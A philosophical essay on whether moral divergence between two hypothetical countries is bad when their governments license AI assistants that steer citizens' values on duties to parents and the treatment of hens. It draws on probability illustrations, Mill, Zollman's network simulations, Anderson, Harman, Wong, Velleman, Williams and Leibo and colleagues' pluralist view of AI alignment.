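### How much is agreement worth?

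Start with even odds that an animal's suffering matters in itself. Suppose that a society which thinks about the question freely gets it right 60% of the time, whichever answer is correct. (The 60% is made up, and real societies aren't this simple.)

Three societies consider the question independently, and all conclude that animal suffering matters. If the claim is true, each society has a 60% chance of accepting it, so the chance that all three do is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. If it is false, each has a 40% chance, so the chance that all three accept it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064. Since the prior odds were even, the probability that the claim is true is now 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.064), or about 77%.

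Now suppose one society thought about it and the other two copied its answer. There is only one judgment, however many people hold it, so the probability is 60%.

Finally, suppose that three governments steer their populations towards the claim for reasons that have nothing to do with whether it's true. The populations would then have been just as likely to accept it if it were false. Their agreement is therefore no evidence either way, and the probability stays at 50%.

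Steering also removes the evidence we could get from disagreement. If three societies think independently and split two to one, the dissenter cancels out one of the others, leaving the majority view with the support of one judgment. If governments produced the split, it gives us no evidence about which view is right.

| How the societies reached their views | All three accept the claim | Two accept it, one rejects it |
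|---|---|---|
| Independently, each right 60% of the time | 77% | 60% |
| Two copied the third | 60% | Cannot happen |
| Governments steered them without regard to truth | 50% | 50% |

So a realist who wants to learn from other societies has a reason to object to steering even when it makes everyone agree. People might have no more evidence about hens if every country used the same approved assistant than if A and B used opposite ones. Models that give similar answers because they learned from similar text raise a milder version of the same problem. If three countries form their moral views by consulting such models, their agreement is closer to copying than to independent thought.

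Real steering is unlikely to be total. Suppose each society has a 50% chance of adopting its government's view, which the government picked as if by tossing a coin, and otherwise thinks for itself. Each society then gets the right answer 55% of the time. If three such societies agree, and their governments picked separately, the probability that they are right is about 65%. Their agreement is still some evidence that they are right, but clearly weaker evidence than it would be without steering.

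The calculation also assumes that free societies are right more often than not, which may be too optimistic when the question is about hens. Everyone who answers it can buy cheap eggs, and the hens have no part in the decision. If this bias towards their own interests made societies right only 40% of the time, three independent societies agreeing that hens' suffering doesn't matter would have only about a 23% chance of being right. Agreement is stronger evidence when it goes against people's interests. If people in B had freely come to accept a view that made their food more expensive, self-interest would not explain it well.

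### Beliefs that suit the government

The same reasoning applies to one person's beliefs. The usual "debunking" argument, as Cofnas describes it, holds that a belief is unjustified if the process that explains why someone holds it doesn't track the truth. Huemer's extreme example is a capricious hypnotist who implants your moral beliefs.

A government usually has better reasons than a capricious hypnotist, but its reasons may have just as little to do with moral truth. Suppose A has no public pensions and wants to keep it that way. It then has a financial reason to license an assistant that tells daughters to stay near their fathers. Cofnas notes that powerful people have often promoted a supposed duty to respect social hierarchies, and that politicians have spread contempt for some groups to strengthen their own position. If A's wish to avoid paying pensions fully explains why the woman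 with the job offer thinks she must stay, we can explain her belief without supposing that it is true.

This doesn't show that her belief is false. A government might promote a true claim because doing so saves money. People in B could be in the same position if their government promotes concern for hens only to help a company that sells egg substitutes. If hens' pain does matter, their belief would be true by luck, and the next government might steer them away from it just as easily.

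Much depends on how the assistant persuades people. If it gives the woman arguments from both sides and she finds one side stronger, her own judgment partly explains her view, even though the government chose the assistant. If it gives her only the arguments for staying, she may weigh them well and still be much too confident. A realist therefore has reason to look at what an assistant leaves out as well as which conclusion it favours. People who can still find the arguments can assess a moral claim directly, so agreement isn't their only evidence.

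It also matters how the officials reached their own view. If they had thought hard about filial duty and were right 60% of the time, the population's belief would be some evidence for that view, but no more than the officials' single judgment, even if a hundred million people came to share it.

### People may know the truth and not act on it

Realists who worry about divergence tend to assume that convergence on the truth would do a lot of good, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in an essay for Forethought that this isn't safe to assume. They think most people with power are more likely to come to hold the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it if realism is true, but that this is still far from certain, even in fairly good conditions with very capable AI advisers.

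Their reason is that, if moral truth doesn't depend on what we want, it may be very far from what we want. The correct view might strike most people as strange or even alien. What happens next depends on how moral belief relates to motivation, which philosophers disagree about.

Internalists think that sincerely believing an act is wrong necessarily gives you some motivation not to do it. If so, people have a reason to avoid learning inconvenient moral truths. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this may be why we don't like being lectured about giving to charity. Externalists think you can believe an act is wrong and be no less willing to do it. If they are right, a whole society could accept the moral truth without changing how it acts. On either view, people might fail to do what morality requires even though they could know what it is.

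People might also ask their AI advisers for help only within limits they had already set. Politicians tend to hire advisers who share their outlook, and they want advice on how to act on it. A government could set such limits for a whole population by licensing only assistants that start from the government's values. If the internalists are right, it might do this because it suspects that an open inquiry into farming would harm its farmers.

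This argument weakens the case against divergence because it implies that people lose less by it. If everyone in A and B came to believe that caging hens is wrong but kept buying the eggs, they would have fewer false beliefs, but the hens would be no better off. But the argument depends heavily on moral truth being strange. Huemer thinks the truth is broadly liberal, and much of liberal morality is already familiar and popular. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't show that he is wrong. Their argument is stronger for moral questions where acting on the answer would require most people to give up a lot, such as how to treat animals, than for questions where many people would gain.

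### A realist can accept more than one way of life

If value pluralism is true, some divergence needn't involve any error. Isaiah Berlin, a British philosopher and historian of ideas, defended a version of pluralism in which no single ranking of the basic values is correct for everyone. One society might care most about loyalty and another about independence, and both might be living well. But he thought the number of genuine values was limited, so a society's approval couldn't make just anything good.

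Enoch's realism is compatible with a view like Berlin's. Enoch claims only that some moral truths are perfectly objective, and he says this is consistent with some values being available only in a particular culture.

For a pluralist, the argument from error mostly fails on the question of deferring to parents. "Family life can go well if grown children defer to their parents" and "Family life can go well if they don't" are compatible, so the third premise would be false. Local circumstances can also affect what a particular person owes. A father in A who has planned his old age around his daughter, as everyone there does, may have a claim on her that a father in B doesn't.

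But A's assistant goes further and tells the woman that she should turn the job down, as if nobody could reasonably choose otherwise. If taking it would also be a sound choice, the assistant has told her something false. Pluralism therefore supports a difference in customs more clearly than it supports steering people towards one custom. Steering may even leave fewer good ways of life open. After twenty years, a quarter of adults in A still reject obedience, and living by their own view may be harder for them than it was when half the country agreed with them. Pluralists also can't accept every custom. A rule that let fathers choose their daughters' husbands would be hard to defend as just another balance between loyalty and independence.

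The case of hens is different, because A gives their pain no weight at all rather than balancing it against cheap food. If animal suffering matters in itself, people in A are failing to see this. If it doesn't, people in B are paying more for their eggs because of a mistake. Here the argument from error does show that at least one population is wrong, though not which one.

### Comparing divergence with the right alternative

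If countries A and B didn't diverge, they might agree on something false. Comparing their divergence only with a world in which everyone has found the truth overlooks this possibility and makes divergence look bad.

Assume again that animal suffering matters, and that each country's assistants would have the same effect in the other country as they do at home. If both countries adopted B's assistants, 80% of adults would end up with the true view, compared with 20% if both adopted A's and 50% under divergence. Someone who thinks both countries are as likely to adopt A's assistants as B's should therefore expect an average of 50% from convergence as well.

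If B's assistants had a 60% chance of winning, the expected share would be 56%, and if they had a 40% chance, it would be 44%. So as far as the number of true beliefs goes, a realist should prefer convergence only if the truth gives a set of values some advantage in spreading. (The averages ignore how much worse it might be for everyone to be wrong at once, which matters for whether divergence offers insurance. They also ignore whether separated groups find better answers sooner.)

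We have little reason to assume that the truth has such an advantage here. A government's assistants could spread because they are cheap, or because the government is powerful. Forethought points out that today's values might be much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. People can also come to sincerely believe what they first accepted under pressure. In 1890, after years of pressure from the American government to end polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. But pressure can spread better views as well as worse ones. Many countries abolished the slave trade partly because Britain pushed them to.

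A and B could also leave their people free to consult either country's assistants, or neither. The two countries might still disagree about hens, and both might be wrong. But if free societies are slightly better than chance at such questions, each country would be somewhat more likely to reach the right answer than if its government had picked one without regard to the truth. People elsewhere would then have some reason to take that answer seriously.

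## When separated groups find better answers sooner

Counting true beliefs after twenty years leaves out what A and B might learn from each other. If they live differently, each can see how the other's way of life turns out. Separate societies can also test several customs at once. If it takes twenty years to judge a custom for looking after old people, one society needs sixty years to try three of them in turn, while three societies can try one each and finish in twenty. So realists might welcome divergence as a way to search for moral truth, and anti-realists might welcome it as a way to find out how to live better.

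This argument works only if people can notice bad results and copy good ones. Governments that steer their populations often have reasons to prevent both.

### Mill's experiments of living

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that different opinions are useful because people make mistakes and mostly see only part of the truth. He thought different "experiments of living" were useful for the same reason. He believed people should be free to try a way of life at their own risk, and that others could then see how well it worked. Mill expected only a few people's experiments to improve on established practice, but he thought life would stagnate without them.

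He wanted people to consider what others had learned. A custom is some evidence of what people have learned from experience. But their experience may have been too narrow, they may have misread it, or the custom may suit most people but not a particular person. The woman in A with the job offer could take A's custom as evidence that staying near a parent often works out well, and still reasonably decide that it wouldn't for her.

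Mill's experimenters choose their own way of life, whereas in A the government does much of the choosing. Mill thought that someone who lets the world choose for him needs only the ability to imitate, and gets no practice in judging what is best. He defended only experiments that don't injure others. If hens' suffering counts morally, A's cages fail that test because they injure the hens.

### What one life can show

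In a 1991 paper, the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asked what an experiment in living could prove. Her main example was Mill's own life, as Schliesser (2024) discusses in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*. Mill's father brought him up on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who judged actions by how much happiness they produce. Mill later had an emotional crisis, and Bentham's theories gave him no remedy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Mill came to think his training had been too intellectual and had ignored his emotional needs. His friends Thomas Carlyle and Samuel Coleridge introduced him to Romantic and conservative ideas, which helped him recover. Afterwards he gave feeling, culture and creativity a larger place in his account of happiness.

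Anderson treats this as a test that Bentham's view failed. On her account, a view of what is good should make sense to the person living by it and explain why their life went wrong and how it got better, which Bentham's view couldn't do for Mill.

It is less clear which part of Bentham's view failed. Mill never gave up the utilitarian tradition, but he became critical of Bentham's psychology. So perhaps Mill's life showed that Bentham was wrong about what makes people happy, not that he was wrong to value happiness. Anderson thinks Mill had the more ambitious aim of showing from experience that some goods are higher than others. One life is weak evidence for that, since another boy with the same upbringing might have thrived.

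Mill's father steered him very thoroughly, yet Mill still learned, which counts against the view that steering rules out learning. But Mill could tell that he was miserable, and he could also read Coleridge. A daughter in A might be just as miserable and have nobody to consult except an assistant that blames her unhappiness on a lack of devotion.

Anderson later applied the idea to whole societies. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried systems of free labour after abolishing slavery. Freed people contested the terms, and in each case their participation led to more freedom than many white abolitionists' moral arguments alone would have produced. Anderson concludes that experiments in living are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone affected can help design and interpret them.

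### When sharing less helps

The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that it can be a mistake for groups trying different things to share all their results as soon as they have them.

He imagines four medical researchers who know an old treatment well and are unsure whether a new one is better. They put the chance that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they think best, so only the last two try the new one. Suppose the new treatment is better, but each of them gets a slightly disappointing result, which has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. If everyone shares results, even the most optimistic researcher's confidence falls to about 46%, and all four go back to the old treatment. Working on the old treatment gives them no evidence about the new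 one, so they never discover their mistake.

The chance that both researchers get such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic one hadn't heard about her colleague's result, she would still have been about 56% confident in the new treatment. She would have tried it again and might have found that it was better.

Zollman then simulated groups of various sizes on a computer, using what philosophers call a network model. Each run went as follows:

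1. Each researcher starts with a random degree of confidence that the new option is better. It really is better, but nobody knows this.
2. Each researcher tries the option that they think is better and sees how well it does.
3. Each researcher adjusts their confidence in light of their own results and the results of the people they are connected to.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until everyone has gone back to the old option, or everyone is more than 99.99% confident that the new one is better.

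He ran this 10,000 times for each group. In some groups everyone saw everyone else's results, while in others the researchers formed a circle and saw only their two neighbours' results. The circles found the better option more often but took longer. Zollman also tried every possible pattern of connections among three to six researchers and found much the same trade-off. Four of the five most reliable patterns had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two. The five fastest had all or nearly all possible links.

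This is because unlucky results spread quickly in a well-connected group. After disappointing results, about four times as many researchers changed options in a highly connected group as in a sparse one. In a sparse group, someone was more likely to keep trying the new option until better results came in. Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers (2025) also simulated the effect on the public in *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake*. When people were unbiased, close connections among scientists made the public less likely to favour the correct theory.

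So separated groups may find better answers more often, but in this kind of simulation they don't find them sooner. Zollman also recommends limiting information only if the group stays connected, so his result doesn't support keeping two countries from hearing anything about each other.

### Only some problems are like this

Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner reran the simulations with different numbers and found that the advantage of sparse groups often disappeared (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2016). In Zollman's version, the old option succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, so they are very hard to tell apart. With six researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, raising the new option's success rate to 51% reduced the circle's advantage to about 2 percentage points. At 53% and above, there was effectively no advantage.

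Larger groups also gained little from sparse connections. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the circle found the better option every time, and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time. But the circle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. Sparse connections helped most when there were few researchers, they collected few results at a time, and the options were almost equally good.

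In some versions, more contact helped. Rosenstock and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which well-connected groups did better when some participants cared only about winning others over, not about the truth. The same happened when researchers often tried an option they thought was worse. Zollman (2012), in *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus*, also found that more contact sometimes helps a group reach both agreement and truth.

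Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that these simulations don't justify cutting contact between real groups, because a group usually can't know in advance which kind of problem it faces. They accept that temporary disagreement helps, since it stops a group from abandoning a good idea too early. But they think there are better ways to achieve this than keeping people apart, such as collecting more results or having people test an option even if they doubt it.

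Moral questions may well be hard in the way that favours separation, because there are few countries and it can take decades to see how a custom turns out. But that slowness also makes delay harmful. If one round took a generation, the difference between 20 rounds and 1,977 would matter a great deal to the daughters and hens living under the worse custom. Governments that steer their populations are also a lot like participants who only want to win others over, which is a reason for more contact between countries.

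### Three small trials or one large one

A simpler calculation shows what separation can and can't do. Suppose that under a new arrangement, a carer visits an ageing parent every day and the children live where they like. This works well for 6 families in 10, compared with 5 in 10 under the old custom, but nobody knows this yet. A group tries the new arrangement with ten families and drops it if it works well for fewer than five.

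A single group has about a 17% chance of dropping the better arrangement through bad luck. If three groups run separate trials, the chance that all three drop it is 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.17, or about 0.5%. If they instead run one trial with the same 30 families, and drop the arrangement if it works for fewer than 15, the chance of dropping it is about 10%. The groups are therefore much less likely to all drop the better arrangement if they run separate trials.

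But separate trials also make it more likely that some group keeps a bad idea. If the new arrangement worked for only 4 families in 10, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one of the three groups kept it.

| Trial | Chance that every group drops a better practice (6 in 10) | Chance that some group keeps a worse practice (4 in 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One group, 10 families | 17% | 37% |
| Three separate groups, 10 families each | 0.5% | 75% |
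| One pooled trial, 30 families | 10% | 18% |

Separation may not help the average family either. When the new arrangement is better, a family in one of the three groups has a 17% chance of living in a group that dropped it, compared with 10% in the pooled trial. The separate groups do better only if those that dropped the arrangement can later learn from those that kept it.

Adding up the three groups' first 30 results would not be enough either, because that would be the same as running the pooled trial. Any group that kept the arrangement has to go on testing it. Suppose such a group tries it with another hundred families and keeps it if it works for at least fifty. The group would then have about a 2% chance of dropping the arrangement if it is the better one and about a 3% chance of keeping it if it is the worse one, so the other groups would have good reason to follow its decision.

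Copying would undo the benefit here too, because if two groups copied the other's decision, the chance of losing the better arrangement everywhere would go back up to 17%.

### Is a steered bloc an experiment?

Not every difference between blocs counts as an experiment. Robert Owen, a British factory owner who later became a socialist, called New Lanark, the factory village he ran in the early nineteenth century, an experiment. He housed and educated his workers and had their children taught his principles from an early age. Schliesser describes the village as very profitable and its results as rather impressive. But Owen didn't share his methods or data, so it is hard to say how good his evidence was. He still claimed that his principles were universal and proposed applying them to the whole country from the top down. A government could easily make the same mistake about its own population.

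People can learn from divergence only if groups try different things, find out how they went, report the results honestly, and are free to adopt what worked. These four conditions come from the calculation and the simulations, not from a standard list. Steered blocs have some trouble meeting each of them.

**Real variety.** Before the steering, A and B each had people who accepted a duty of obedience and people who rejected it. Twenty years later the two countries together have the same mix, so steering has changed where the views are held without adding new ones. Variety may even fall if both governments rely on AI models that give similar answers to most social questions.

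But some practices can be tested only by a whole country. One family can't test a public pension, or a custom that works only if almost everyone follows it. Schliesser describes the philosopher Ryan Muldoon's argument that large experiments can test rules for living together as well as individual ideas of a good life. Blocs could be useful for this kind of experiment.

Daughters and fathers in A live with the results of obedience, so they will notice some of them. But many will also ask the assistant what their experience means, and it may tell a daughter who stays and regrets it to try harder to be grateful. Mill might have learned much less from his crisis if his father had been his only adviser. People will get even less feedback about the hens, because nobody will find out how they fare unless someone chooses to look.

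**Honest reporting.** After promoting obedience for twenty years, A's government will want to say that the policy went well. If it would say so whatever happened, people in B learn nothing from the claim. Even B's assistants might repeat it, because they may have learned from text that A's government published. People in B would do better to rely on journalists, independent researchers and relatives in A, which again requires more contact between the countries.

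The hardest condition for a steered bloc to meet is probably that its people are free to adopt what worked elsewhere. If B's arrangements for old people turn out better, a family in A needs to hear about them and be allowed to copy them. But A's government may block the AI assistants that would recommend doing so. And if its steering has worked, many people in A won't want to copy B, because they will think that leaving a parent is wrong however happy the parent is.

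A government could meet these conditions by favouring one kind of assistant for ten years while letting people use others, allowing outsiders to collect and publish the results, and agreeing in advance to reconsider. But it would have to give up much of its control over what people think.

### Who decides whether a trial succeeded?

The objection that worries me most here would be out of place in medicine, where doctors mostly agree on what a recovery is.

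In Zollman's simulations, too, everyone agrees on what counts as success. People who disagree about morality may not agree on that, and may then judge each trial by the values it was supposed to test.

Suppose A and B study the same 200 families and agree on all the facts. In the 100 families where the daughter stayed at home, 80 fathers have daily company and 30 daughters have work they chose. In the 100 where she moved away, 40 fathers have daily company and 75 daughters have work they chose. People in A conclude that daughters should stay because they care more about the fathers' company, while people in B conclude the opposite because they care more about the daughters' work. Studying more families wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because they already agree on the numbers.

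The problem is worse for hens, because A's measure of success excludes them completely and cages work very well if the only goal is cheap eggs.

Steering can also change the judgments people would use to evaluate a custom, along with the custom itself. After twenty years, most people in A may sincerely say that an obedient life is a good one, and we couldn't tell how much of that view they had learned from living it and how much the assistant had taught them. Mill similarly worried that people who always conform to custom eventually have no inclinations of their own to consult.

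Anderson judges a moral change by how it came about rather than where it ended up. Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks how we can know that the world learned something when it turned against slavery, without assuming our present beliefs are right. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes that a change is likely to be progress if it came from learning or discovery, such as an experiment in living or a reduction in bias. By this standard, neither A nor B can claim progress if people changed their minds only because their government picked the assistant.

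This helps, but it doesn't solve the problem completely, because people also disagree about what counts as bias. Someone in B may say that A's view is biased because it ignores the hens, and someone in A may reply that hens' pain doesn't matter, so there is nothing to ignore. In Anderson's best examples, the people whose interests were ignored could speak up and take part, as freed people did after slavery. Hens can't, so someone else has to decide whether they count, which is what A and B disagree about.

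The objection is weaker when a custom fails by its own supporters' standards. If A's government defends obedience as a cure for loneliness, but fathers whose daughters stayed are just as lonely as other fathers, people in A have a reason to reconsider that doesn't depend on B's values. Trials can also reveal options that do well by both countries' standards. Suppose the daughters in a third group of 100 families work and live nearby, and as a result 80 fathers have daily company and 75 daughters have work they chose. Each country could see, without changing its priorities, that this arrangement is at least as good as its own custom on both counts and better on one.

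Trials can do less in the case of the hens. B could show that eggs from uncaged hens cost only slightly more, which would give people in A less of a motive to avoid the question. Something like this may have happened with slavery, if abolition did depend on wage labour becoming a workable alternative. But the price of eggs wouldn't show anyone in A that a hen's pain matters. People there would still need to hear the arguments, and their government decides which assistants can present those arguments.

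## Anti-realist reasons to accept divergence

People in A and B may judge every custom by their own values. Some anti-realists will say that there is nothing else to judge by, so neither country need be mistaken. Relativists and pragmatists have defended this view in several ways. Pragmatists ask how well moral ideas help people live, rather than whether they match moral facts. These arguments give us fairly good reason to accept that A and B differ in their views about parents, but much weaker reason to accept what the two governments do, because a government may choose values that its people don't hold.

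### How two moralities can both be valid

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman thought of morality as a kind of agreement. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, his 1975 paper "Moral relativism defended" argued that morality arises when a group of people reach a tacit understanding about their relations with one another. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, then derived relativism from two assumptions:

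1. A moral demand applies to someone only if they accept it, or fail to accept it only because they don't know the relevant non-moral facts, haven't reasoned something through, or have a non-moral mental defect such as irrationality.
2. Two people can accept different moral demands, with no deeper shared demand that explains the difference, even though neither of them is ignorant or irrational.

Accepting a demand here means intending to act on it. If both assumptions are true, different people can be subject to different basic demands.

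Harman's first example is cruelty to animals. He thinks a typical middle-class American is subject to a demand not to make animals suffer needlessly. But he concludes from Brandt's study of the Hopi that a typical Hopi didn't accept such a strong demand, and that this wasn't due to ignorance or poor reasoning. Someone in B could take the same view of farmers in A. She could still condemn cages at home, but according to Harman, she would be misusing moral language if she told a farmer in A that it was wrong of him to use them, because he doesn't accept the morality she is judging him by.

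Whether the demand still applies to people in A may depend on how they came to reject it. If their assistants told them that hens hardly feel pain, they are ignorant of a relevant fact, and the demand may still apply to them. But suppose they know what hens feel, and the assistants changed only how much they care. Support for the view that animal suffering matters in itself fell from 50% to 20% in A. If nobody's view rests on ignorance or bad reasoning, the demand now applies to 30 fewer adults in every 100. A government could then free people from a moral demand just by getting them to stop caring about it.

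Many people will take this as a reason to doubt the first assumption. Harman defends it by arguing that moral demands differ from legal ones, because anyone subject to a moral demand has a compelling reason to comply. Externalists reply that a person can have a reason that justifies an action without having one that would motivate them to do it. Harman answers that they have given no evidence that "reason" has these two meanings, though he admits that he can't prove the assumption.

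David Wong's relativism places more limits on what a community's morality can be. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong (2023) argues that moralities emerged from human culture to help people cooperate and to give each person's motives some coherence. Several moralities can do this well, so no single one is true, but not every morality is adequate. He compares traditions that value relationships and community with ones that value personal autonomy and rights, which is close to the dispute between A and B over parents. A review of Wong's earlier book *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that people in such disputes often share basic values but disagree about which matter more. A father in B might therefore understand why a daughter in A stays at home, without thinking his own daughter should.

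Wong could probably accept either country's custom, but he would want to know how it worked in practice. If most daughters in A obeyed resentfully and avoided the duty whenever they could, the custom would serve both cooperation and coherence badly. It is harder to see how his limits would protect the hens. Those limits come from human nature and from what moralities do for people, and people can cooperate very well while keeping hens in cages.

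J. David Velleman, another American philosopher, tries to explain how a community's customs could give its members real reasons to act. In a chapter of LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, he compares reasons to directions. "Straight ahead" is the right way to Washington Square for someone walking south on Fifth Avenue, but not for someone walking north. Velleman thinks that asking what reasons people have apart from any community's way of life makes as little sense as asking which directions are correct from no position at all.

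On his account, these reasons have force because we need to deal with other people. We have to interpret one another quickly, so members of a community settle on ordinary ways of feeling and acting. A daughter in A who stays with her sick father doesn't have to explain herself. If she leaves, she has to justify it by pointing to something else that people in A ordinarily care about. In B, a daughter who gives up her job to stay with him may have to explain herself instead.

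Velleman thinks some ways of life are more advanced than others because they make it easier for people to understand themselves and one another. But a community's reasons to change depend on how it already lives, so A and B could both make progress without becoming more alike. Someone in B can still look for reasons within A's way of life. If people in A already condemn cruelty to dogs, for example, she could ask them why hens are different.

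However, steering undermines part of Velleman's argument. He expects customs to favour mutual benefit because people arrive at them through "spontaneous, unmanaged coordination". In an example he borrows from David Hume, two people row a boat with one oar each. If either slacks off, the boat goes round in circles, so they settle on a pace that gets them there without exhausting anyone. When a government decides how much daughters owe their fathers, fathers and daughters don't have to find an arrangement that suits them both. The government's rule might still be good for daughters, but Velleman's argument no longer gives us a reason to expect it.

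### Living together without agreeing

The American pragmatist philosopher Richard Rorty thought people make moral progress by coming to care about a wider range of others, not by seeing some deep truth more clearly. He compared this progress to "sewing together a very large, elaborate, polychrome quilt". He thought small similarities help people care about others. His example, in a 1993 essay on human rights, was cherishing our parents and children, which he said we have in common with many animals.

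Rorty's picture supports accepting differences, but not keeping populations apart. People have to meet, or at least hear about one another's lives, to notice what they have in common. If A and B block each other's assistants, and those assistants were one way of hearing about the other country, the two populations have fewer chances to notice what they share.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) apply Rorty's idea to AI in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they present the views as their own. They reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the claim that people would eventually agree on a single ethics if they had enough time and information, reasoned well, and were free from bias and coercion. They think it underlies proposals such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's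 "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly the idea that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if we knew more and thought faster.

Their argument has four main parts. They first claim that the axiom is optional. They suspect that people who work on AI safety can do without convergence, just as mathematicians can replace Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and get a different but consistent geometry.

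They also doubt the axiom. People disagree about whether fairness means equal shares, shares according to need or rewards for effort, and these disagreements seem to persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. One reason may be that we often follow rules without knowing what they do. If a society punishes people for breaking pointless rules as well as important ones, its members can't easily tell which are which. Standards of good argument also vary between groups, so people may not agree on what would settle a dispute.

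Next, they point out that societies already function without moral agreement. Members of opposing parties can pass laws together if they follow the legislature's rules, and people may accept a court's decision because they respect the process. Finally, the researchers worry that trying to build one set of values into AI would become coercive, because it would treat people who didn't share those values as mistaken. It could also provoke resistance and make it harder to cooperate on the dangers of AI. They would rather AI developers ask how people can live together than how to align AI with "human values".

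We can't tell from disagreement in existing societies what people would think under ideal conditions, but the practical advice doesn't depend on the axiom being false. If people in A and B would agree only after a thousand years of careful thought, they still need a way to handle their disputes until then, which a realist could accept too.

Leibo and colleagues propose four design principles:

- **Contextual grounding.** An AI system should have enough information about the situation, such as the region, the people's roles and the local customs. An assistant in A should know that fathers there often plan their old age around a daughter.
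- **Community customisation.** Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within broader limits set by society. A religious congregation and a support group for carers might want different advice about parents.
- **Continual adaptation.** Systems should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval as norms change.
- **Polycentric governance.** Users, app developers, platforms and regulators should each make some of the decisions about how AI behaves. "Polycentric" means having several centres of authority.

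Communities could follow these principles without each training its own model. One company could provide a general model with basic safeguards, and other developers could adapt it. An assistant built this way might help the woman who was offered the job and her father work out who could visit him and how often she could come home, without deciding how much a daughter owes a parent.

Leibo and colleagues want AI to manage conflict in this way because they think conflict is dangerous mainly when courts, negotiation and other ways of handling it fail. They also worry about any person, group or AI system gaining enough power to ignore everyone else. They deny that their view is relativism or that it permits anything. Societies can still condemn war crimes, for instance, but they would defend this as a principle that protects peaceful coexistence, not as a timeless truth.

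This approach works best for those who can make trouble when others ignore them. Daughters in A can do this but hens can't, so A could be very stable while keeping its hens in cages. In an earlier paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo and other researchers acknowledge that people's sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour as well as help them cooperate.

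### Does the lack of a neutral standard mean people shouldn't object?

If no standard is neutral between A's values and B's, it may seem that people in B shouldn't object to what happens in A.

The English philosopher Bernard Williams attacked this inference in *Morality* (1972). He considered a popular form of relativism on which "right" can only mean "right for a given society", and on which it is therefore wrong for one society to condemn another's values or interfere with them. That conclusion uses "wrong" in a non-relative sense, which the view has already ruled out. If "wrong" only means "wrong for a given society", then a society's own morality determines whether its members may criticise another society, and it might even require them to protest.

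A relativist can reply by giving up on a neutral duty of tolerance and looking for one within each morality instead. Velleman, following Sharon Street, distinguishes norms that hold independently of every perspective from norms that hold separately within each one. He calls the second kind "ubiquitous" and gives the taboo against incest as an example. Perhaps every adequate morality has its own reasons for tolerance.

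Wong argues for something close to this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks serious moral disagreements are inevitable, so any adequate morality will include a value he calls accommodation. Sullivan (2016), in *Moral Relativism and Chinese Philosophy*, describes accommodation as a commitment to supporting "noncoercive and constructive relations" with people whose ethical beliefs conflict with one's own. This fits Wong's account of what moralities are for, since people who can't get along with anyone who disagrees with them will find it hard to cooperate.

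The reply avoids Williams's objection, but it supports only limited tolerance. Accommodation is one value among several, and someone in B might think that the hens' suffering sometimes outweighs it. The reply also leaves people in B free to criticize A's farms, for example by publishing films of them and arguing with anyone in A willing to listen.

Accommodation also applies inside A. Many adults there still reject obedience to parents, and a government that blocks every assistant that might agree with them does little to support noncoercive relations with them. Wong's argument may therefore give people in B reason both to tolerate A's custom and to criticise how A's government maintains it.

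Williams himself later defended a "relativism of distance". He thought we needn't ask whether a way of life was right or wrong if we couldn't adopt it now, such as the life of a Bronze Age chief. But A and B exist at the same time, and people in either country could live as people do in the other, so Williams's relativism gives them no reason to stop judging each other.

### Whose standards are A's standards?

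A relativist who wants to respect A's morality has to know what it is. When the steering begins, adults in A are evenly split over obedience to parents, so the government can't claim to follow a shared standard by licensing an assistant that promotes obedience. After twenty years most adults accept obedience, which makes the claim more plausible, but the government's own assistants produced that agreement.

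Suppose a view becomes the community's standard once two-thirds of adults hold it, and support rises steadily from 50% to 75%, passing two-thirds during the fourteenth year. A daughter who moves away in year 10 breaks no communal rule, but her younger sister breaks one by doing the same in year 15, even if they have equally good jobs and the same father. The two-thirds threshold is made up, but any threshold between 50% and 75% would give a similar result.

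Relativists can reply that parents, priests and rulers have always taught people what to value, and that few moralities would be left if this disqualified them. Velleman ties reasons to the way of life that prevails in a community, which suggests that the ministry's values could become the community's once people live by them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks steered values can never be a people's own, but it doesn't justify the steering. Half the population rejected the ministry's values when it started promoting them, and many people's later acceptance doesn't show that the ministry was deferring to the community.

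It may be more useful to ask whether people can still change the morality they live by. If daughters in A can hear objections to obedience, find others who share them and persuade their neighbours, the custom is theirs in a fuller sense than if it survives because nobody hears the objections. Harman's idea of morality as an agreement also supports this. If the ministry writes the terms and nobody else can renegotiate them, the result isn't much like an agreement between people about how to treat one another.

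A country also contains more than one moral community. Velleman admits that he simplifies by writing as if each person belonged to exactly one. Harman notes that a person typically accepts more than one morality, and that these can conflict. The woman with the job offer might have a strict family, a profession that expects people to move for work, and a religion that teaches kindness to animals. If outsiders treat the government's view as "A's morality", they side with the government in a disagreement among people in A, and perhaps also in a conflict among the moralities she accepts.

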